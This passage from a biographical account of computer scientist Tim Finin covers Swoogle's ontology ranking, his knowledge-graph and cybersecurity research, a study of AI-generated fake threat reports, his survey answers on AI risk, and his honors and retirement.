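The group called this method OntoRank. In the group's April 2005 collection, only 280 FOAF documents referred directly to the Web of Trust ontology, and PageRank placed it 29th. OntoRank placed it 8th because the FOAF ontology, which many documents use, refers to it.

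Swoogle also ranked individual terms, since a publisher may want a class from one ontology and a property from another. It divided each document's rank among the terms in it, favoring terms that the document used often and that many other documents used. Swoogle found more than 300 terms that appeared to mean "person". FOAF's "Person" ranked first, with about 1.26 million individuals in 74,589 documents. A mistyped version of the same term, "person" with a lowercase p, ranked sixth because 217 documents used it, although none defined it.

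### Whether the ranking worked

Ding, Pan and colleagues tested OntoRank against PageRank on ten one-word queries, such as "name", "date" and "country", over 330,000 documents. They counted the ontologies among the first 20 results.

| Query | OntoRank | PageRank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| country | 9 | 4 |
| location | 12 | 6 |
| person | 10 | 7 |
| title | 13 | 12 |
| Average of all ten | 11.1 | 7.9 |

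OntoRank did better on every query, and by about 40% on average. But the formula adds points to ontologies by design, so the test mainly confirmed that this bonus had the intended effect. It didn't measure whether the ontologies were relevant or well made, or whether people preferred the results. The group acknowledged in the paper that they had done no formal evaluation of Swoogle. They planned to compare its results with human judgments, which they expected to be laborious. They reported several million hits since spring 2004, with hundreds of regular users and thousands of casual ones.

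### Growth and closure

Swoogle's index grew quickly. The first version had indexed about 11,000 documents by the time of the 2004 paper. That September, Finin (2004), in *Swoogle indexing and retrieval service for semantic web documents*, announced a new version with more than 135,000. The index reached 368,000 documents and 70 million triples in May 2005, and later 1.3 million documents and almost 240 million triples. In February 2008, Semantic Focus (2008) reported 2.3 million documents for Swoogle and 7 million for Falcons, a Chinese rival.

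Most of the growth was in data rather than ontologies, which made up 13% of the first 11,000 documents but only about 1% of the roughly 700,000 in the index later in 2005. In the April 2005 collection, 60% of the documents were RSS files, which websites generate automatically to announce new posts, and another 24% were FOAF documents.

Finin reported on a mailing list that Swoogle had over a million error-free documents, but that only about 5% of them contained anything that helped define a term. Halpin objected in reply that automatically generated RSS data skewed almost all statistics about the semantic web, and that ordinary XML could do nearly the same job. Swoogle's figures on document types support this. The document count showed that software was producing RDF, but gave little evidence of whether anyone was using the meanings it encoded.

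UMBC ebiquity dates the Swoogle project from February 1, 2004 to May 1, 2010, but gives no reason for its end. The website stayed up for years afterward. ArnoldIT's *Semantic Search Failure Rate* (2015), a check of semantic search services, still listed Swoogle as offering a search over 10,000 ontologies, while many rivals returned only error pages.

### A meeting room and a study of Twitter

Harry Chen, another of Finin's doctoral students, applied semantic web languages to physical spaces such as meeting rooms. His 2004 dissertation describes the Context Broker Architecture (CoBrA), which he developed with Finin and Joshi. A phone, a projector and a door sensor in a meeting room each have only part of the information about what is happening there. In CoBrA, an agent called a broker combined their reports into one shared model written in OWL.

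The broker could then reason about the reports. If a sensor detected someone's phone in the room, the broker could infer that the owner was there too. If another sensor placed the owner in a different building at the same time, the broker could use the ontology's rules about space to infer that one of the reports had to be wrong. The group built a prototype called EasyMeeting, which used such conclusions to greet participants, dim the lights and bring up the speaker's slides. People could also set policies on what the broker might reveal about them.

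Other ebiquity students worked on blogs and social networks. In 2007 Akshay Java, Xiaodan Song, Finin and Belle Tseng published *Why We Twitter*, an early study of Twitter, which was then about a year old. They collected about 1.3 million public posts by about 76,000 users over two months and examined the posts and the network of who followed whom.

Most posts were about daily life. Roughly one in eight was part of a conversation, and about 13% contained a link. The study distinguished three kinds of user: those who mainly supplied information, those who mainly sought it, and those who mainly kept up with friends. One person could play different roles in different communities. The researchers inferred these motives from behavior and did not ask users. People who had joined by spring 2007 may also have differed from those who joined later.

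### The dispute over the semantic web's success

Under the original plan, people everywhere would publish data and ontologies independently, and software agents would find and combine them. By the 2010s many people in the field thought this had not happened. Vatant (2014) argued that the semantic web would never be a natural part of the web as long as people had to search it through a special engine such as Swoogle or Sindice, and he considered these engines already things of the past.

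Three years later, a mailing-list thread called *What Happened to the Semantic Web?* included a chat log in which participants checked the field's old websites. They found that a question-and-answer site no longer responded and a news site carried only calls for conference papers. Abandoned websites are good evidence that a community has become less active, but weaker evidence that its ideas failed, because others can adopt them under another name.

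Tummarello made a version of that argument in April 2014, when the Sindice team announced it was ending support for its search engine. He wrote that with Schema.org, a vocabulary for describing the contents of web pages, Google and other companies had "effectively embraced the vision" of the semantic web. A website could now add structured data to its ordinary pages, and the major search engines would read it.

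Schema.org also avoided a problem that Swoogle had exposed. A publisher who wanted to describe a person on the semantic web had to choose among more than 300 competing terms, and Swoogle could only recommend the most popular. The search companies instead backed a single vocabulary and gave websites a reason to use it. This made the data easier to combine, but it also gave a few companies much of the control over the vocabulary, which the semantic web's designers had hoped everyone would share.

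Defenders of the semantic web also point to knowledge graphs, collections of facts stored as entities and the labeled relations between them. Google introduced a large one in 2012 to support its search results. The basic unit of a knowledge graph is much the same as an RDF triple, and many knowledge graphs use RDF itself. The main difference is that one organization usually builds a knowledge graph and decides what goes into it, so its programs don't have to find and reconcile files written by strangers, as Swoogle's users did.

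A recent public project comes closer to the original plan. In September 2026, UMBC's *NSF launches Open Knowledge Network* reported that the US National Science Foundation had opened a network of 43 connected knowledge graphs with tens of billions of facts. The graphs cover health, the environment, justice, manufacturing and national security, and anyone can use them. The network holds far more facts than Swoogle ever indexed, but they come from a coordinated program, whereas Swoogle's came from huge numbers of separately published files. The network is therefore better evidence that linked, machine-readable data has lasting value than that the web as a whole would come to work this way.

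## Knowledge graphs, security, honors and views on AI, 2007 to 2026

Most of the facts Swoogle indexed came from people who wrote them in RDF or from software that exported them from databases. Far more of what people know is in ordinary prose. From 2007 Finin worked increasingly on programs that turn prose into knowledge graphs. This was close to the reverse of his early work in 1980, when he wrote the knowledge by hand so that a program could understand the text.

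That year he became an affiliate scientist at the Human Language Technology Center of Excellence at Johns Hopkins University. Finin lists two sabbaticals there, in 2007–08 (shared with the university's Applied Physics Laboratory) and 2014–15. His September 2025 CV lists the affiliation as current.

### Extracting facts from text

UMBC ebiquity's *Tags*, an index of the group's papers, includes two from 2009 that Finin wrote with large teams from the center and elsewhere. One is about filling a knowledge base from text, and the other is about cross-document coreference, which means deciding whether mentions in different documents refer to the same thing. For example, a program that reads about "J. Smith" in one article and "Mayor Smith" in another has to decide whether to record one person or two. A wrong choice either splits one person's facts between two entries or merges two people into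 one.

The center's main system for this work was KELVIN, short for Knowledge Extraction, Linking, Validation and Inference. *KELVIN* (McNamee, Mayfield and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that builds a knowledge base about people, organizations and places from a large collection of text. *From Strings to Things*, a 2017 talk by Finin, Lawrie and colleagues, reports that the system by then accepted documents in English, Chinese and Spanish.

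The team entered KELVIN in annual evaluations run by NIST, the US standards agency. In the "Cold Start" task, a system begins with an empty knowledge base and must fill it from the documents provided. For the 2016 round, Finin, Lawrie and colleagues tried linking what KELVIN found in all three languages to Freebase, a large public knowledge graph, and extracted more kinds of relation than the task required.

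Finin's students at UMBC worked on other sources. Zareen Syed built a knowledge base from Wikipedia for a 2010 dissertation. Varish Mulwad's 2015 dissertation was about working out what a table's rows and columns mean. Both also worked with Finin on cybersecurity.

### From a warning to an alert

Security analysts often have the information they need before an attack but don't see it in time. *Cyber-All-Intel* (Mittal, Joshi and Finin, 2019) gives the example of WannaCry, a ransomware attack of May 12, 2017. Microsoft had published a patch for the underlying flaw on March 14, and on April 14 a hacker group had leaked a tool for exploiting it. The NotPetya attack used the same flaw on June 27, more than three months after the patch.

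Syed, Finin and others published the Unified Cybersecurity Ontology (UCO) in 2016. It combines the vocabularies of several security standards, so that a program can merge data from tools that describe the same attack in different terms. The same year, Sudip Mittal, Finin and three colleagues used it in CyberTwitter, which converted tweets about software flaws into RDF and applied rules to decide when to alert a user. Cyber-All-Intel extended the approach to more sources. Its collection had 85,190 entries from a public database of vulnerabilities, 351,004 tweets, 25,146 Reddit and blog posts, and a few posts from the dark web.

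Suppose the system collects a warning that a malicious website can let remote attackers run code of their choice in Internet Explorer or crash the browser. A program trained on security text picks out the important terms and the relations between them, and records them as triples using UCO terms. Mittal and colleagues list these triples, among others, paraphrased here.

| Subject | Relation | Object |
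| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet Explorer | is a | Product |
| Internet Explorer | has the vulnerability | execute arbitrary code |
| Internet Explorer | has the vulnerability | denial of service |
| execute arbitrary code | has the attacker | remote attackers |
| execute arbitrary code | has the means | crafted website |
| Internet Explorer | is the same as | Internet Explorer in DBpedia |

DBpedia is a public knowledge graph derived from Wikipedia. Linking to it gives the system facts that may be missing from the warning, such as that Microsoft makes Internet Explorer.

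The analyst supplies a profile of the organization's computers, listing the operating system, the installed programs and their versions. The system then applies if-then rules to check first that a piece of intelligence is valid and current, and then whether it concerns something in the profile. If so, it raises an alert.

These rules work only on facts that the graph states or implies, and a graph is poor at finding things that are merely similar. The system therefore also stores a vector for each term, a list of numbers calculated mostly from the words that appear near it. Terms that appear in similar contexts have vectors close together. Each node in the graph links to its vector, and the query software uses the graph or the vectors, depending on the question.

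An analyst might ask for an alert if MySQL, a database program, has a vulnerability similar to denial of service. The system answers in three steps:

1. It searches the vectors for terms close to "denial of service" and uses the graph to discard any that aren't vulnerabilities.
2. It lists the vulnerabilities that the graph records for MySQL.
3. It raises an alert if the two lists overlap.

The system can also link a warning to products other than the one it names. Firefox and the email program Thunderbird come from the same developer and share much of their code, so an alert about one is a reason to investigate the other.

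### How well it worked

Mittal and colleagues tested the stages separately. Graduate students who knew the field compared the extracted triples with the original text for 250 random samples. They marked 83% correct, 9% partly correct and 8% wrong.

To test the searches, the students put together 56 groups of similar products, attacks and vulnerabilities. The measure was mean average precision, which is 1 if a search always puts all the right items at the top of its list. The graph alone scored 0.43, the vectors alone 0.69, and the two together 0.80. This is the paper's best evidence for the combined design, because all three methods had the same task.

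Five assessors then judged 55 alerts and rated 43 useful, 9 possibly useful and 3 useless. These ratings are good, but they don't measure how many threats the system missed. A different test suggests that it could miss a lot. When the group looked for known similar items among neighboring vectors, 84% of the results were right, but they included only 24% of the items that should have been there. The group also didn't run the system inside a working security team, where analysts would have had to act on its alerts.

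Researchers in 2026 still build such graphs, but they use large language models to read the text. In *TRACE*, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026) combine 24 databases with research papers, attack reports and repair notices in a graph of about 4.7 million nodes. They say their ontology integrates and extends earlier ones, including both versions of UCO. When their system extracts a new item, it uses vectors to find the 20 closest existing nodes, and a language model then judges whether any of the close matches is the same thing. In their tests, 86% of the extracted items were correct, and the system found 77% of those it should have. These results can't be compared with the 2019 ones because the tests differ too much.

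UCO's future is less certain. Xu and colleagues complain that many security graphs depend on a fixed ontology with a narrow set of concepts, which makes new kinds of threat hard to add. *ANCHOR* (2026) builds threat graphs without committing to an ontology in advance. The coreference problem from 2009 also remains. *BEACON* (2026) cites reports on a single hacking campaign that spell the attackers' name differently, as "Cl0p" or "Clop", and argues that no existing method reliably builds one graph from different publishers' reports.

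### False threat reports

Programs that collect facts from public text also collect falsehoods. In 2021 Priyanka Ranade, Finin and three colleagues published a study of whether security professionals could recognize false threat reports written by an early language model.

The ten participants were professionals with an average of 15 years' experience. Each labeled 28 genuine texts and 28 false ones as true or fake, without using a search engine.

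| Text | Judged true | Judged fake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine (280 judgments) | 206 | 74 |
| AI-generated (280 judgments) | 220 | 60 |

The professionals accepted 79% of the false reports and 74% of the genuine ones. Overall, they were right 47.5% of the time, which is about chance. (The paper also gives an accuracy of 36.8%, which doesn't match its own counts.) These figures combine all the judgments, so they don't show how many of the ten people did badly.

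Ten people is a small sample, and in practice analysts can look things up. The study is good evidence that the reports were hard to identify as fake from the writing alone, but weaker evidence that analysts would have acted on them. Software may be easier to mislead. The group also ran a false report about the SolarWinds hack, a major attack discovered in 2020, through a program that extracts knowledge graphs. Queries to the graph about the hack then returned invented attack methods mixed with real ones.

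The researchers presented their conclusions to a general audience that June in The Conversation's *Study shows AI-generated fake reports fool experts*. They warned that false reports could distract analysts from real vulnerabilities, and predicted a possible arms race between people who generate misinformation and people who detect it. They suggested training software to spot the subtle grammatical mistakes in generated text, and checking claims against several sources. They also thought similar text could fool medical experts, and illustrated this with a made-up abstract about COVID-19 vaccines, but they had tested only security professionals.

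A later paper, *What if, Behind the Curtain, There Is Only an LLM?* (Pietrzak, Mączka and Niemiec, 2025), supports the main finding. In a similar test with a different small model, professionals were also right about 50% of the time. The paper's detection software did much better, at 98.5% on its test set and 88.5% on unfamiliar data. Detectors of this kind may need constant retraining as models write better, whereas checking a claim against independent sources doesn't depend on how well the text is written.

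### Answers to a survey on AI risk

The false-report study was about people misusing AI. A decade earlier, Alexander Kruel had asked Finin about a more drastic danger in a series of interviews with AI researchers for LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in the subject. The series began in 2011, and AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 participants and estimates that it ended in 2012, so Finin's answers probably date from one of those two years.

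| Question | Finin's answer |
| --- | --- |
| When is there a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of roughly human-level machine intelligence, if no global catastrophe halts progress? | 20/100/200 years |
| How likely is human extinction as a result of badly done AI? | 0.001 |
| How likely is a human-level AI to modify itself up to massive superhuman intelligence within hours, days or less than five years? | 0.0001/0.0001/0.01 |
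| Is it important to work out how to make AI provably friendly before attempting to solve artificial general intelligence? | No. |
| Do possible risks from AI outweigh other existential risks, such as those from advanced nanotechnology? | No. |
| How does awareness of the risks compare with the ideal level? | About right. |
| Is there a milestone after which you would expect human-level AI within five years? | Passing a well constructed, open ended turing test. |

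He gave no reasons for any of these. Kruel used "badly done" to mean a general AI that can modify itself and that nobody has proved safe. The 0.001 is therefore an estimate of the chance of extinction if someone builds such a system, not of the overall risk from AI.

Finin expected human-level AI much later than most of the others did. Counted from 2012, his three dates are 2032, 2112 and 2212. AI Impacts reports medians of 2025, 2035 and 2070 among the twenty people who gave complete answers. The comparison is rough because Kruel changed the question's wording during the series. Finin was closer to the majority on extinction, which most participants found implausible. Pat Hayes, whose answers appeared in the same post, put the probability at zero and called the idea "ludicrous".

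Finin's milestone is hard to apply because he didn't specify how long the Turing test should last or who should judge it. In the test, a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A machine that can pass for human over five minutes of small talk might fail after an hour with an expert judge.

He returned to Turing in a talk for UMBC's library in April 2024. In the abstract of *After 75 Years of AI, Can Machines Think?*, Finin (2024) wrote that systems like ChatGPT made many people wonder whether the answer might now be yes. He planned to discuss risks more immediate than extinction, namely systems that make things up, the spread of disinformation, and upheaval in copyright and education, and to finish with the good that AI could do. He gave a version of the talk under the same title at a retirement community on April 10, 2025 (Finin, 2025). He gave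 no new timeline or probability in either abstract, and did not withdraw the answers he gave Kruel.

### Honors

Finin's awards mostly recognize his work on agents and the web, and not his research on language or security.

| Year | Honor | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | Fellow, Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents | Work on agent communication languages |
| 2009 | IEEE Computer Society Edward J. McCluskey Technical Achievement Award | "Pioneering contributions to Distributed Intelligent Systems" |
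| 2012 | UMBC Presidential Research Professor, for three years | None listed in his CV |
| 2013 | Fellow, AAAI (Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) | Knowledge sharing among agents and on the web, and service to the field |
| 2018 | Fellow, ACM (Association for Computing Machinery) | Theory and practice of knowledge sharing in distributed systems and on the web |
| 2026 | Washington Academy of Sciences Distinguished Career Award in Computer Science | Contributions to intelligent agents, the semantic web and KQML |

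He has also held UMBC's Willard and Lillian Hackerman Chair in Engineering since 2017, according to his CV. From 2013 to 2022 he co-edited Viewpoints, the opinion section of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*.

When UMBC announced the 2026 award, Anupam Joshi, by then the university's chief AI officer, credited Finin with shaping both the semantic web and "Agentic AI systems". Joshi has worked with Finin for more than two decades, so he was not a neutral judge. He also praised Finin as a mentor, and Finin's 2024 CV lists about thirty doctoral students he supervised or co-supervised.

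### Retirement and present role

Finin became the founding director of UMBC's Center for Artificial Intelligence in 2023. From 2021 to 2025, he also led a $220,000 National Science Foundation project to bring research on AI and cybersecurity into the classroom.

He retired from the faculty in August 2025. UMBC's *Emeritus Faculty and Staff*, an undated page written after he retired, lists him as emeritus and as the center's current director. According to the page, he has since kept people at the university informed about AI and its effects on academic life and work. UMBC's *Professor Tim W. Finin*, also undated, lists him as a research professor, a position outside the tenure track that a retired professor can hold.

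UMBC called him a research professor and the center's director in its award announcement, published shortly before the academy's banquet on May 7, 2026. This is the most recent dated evidence that he runs the center.
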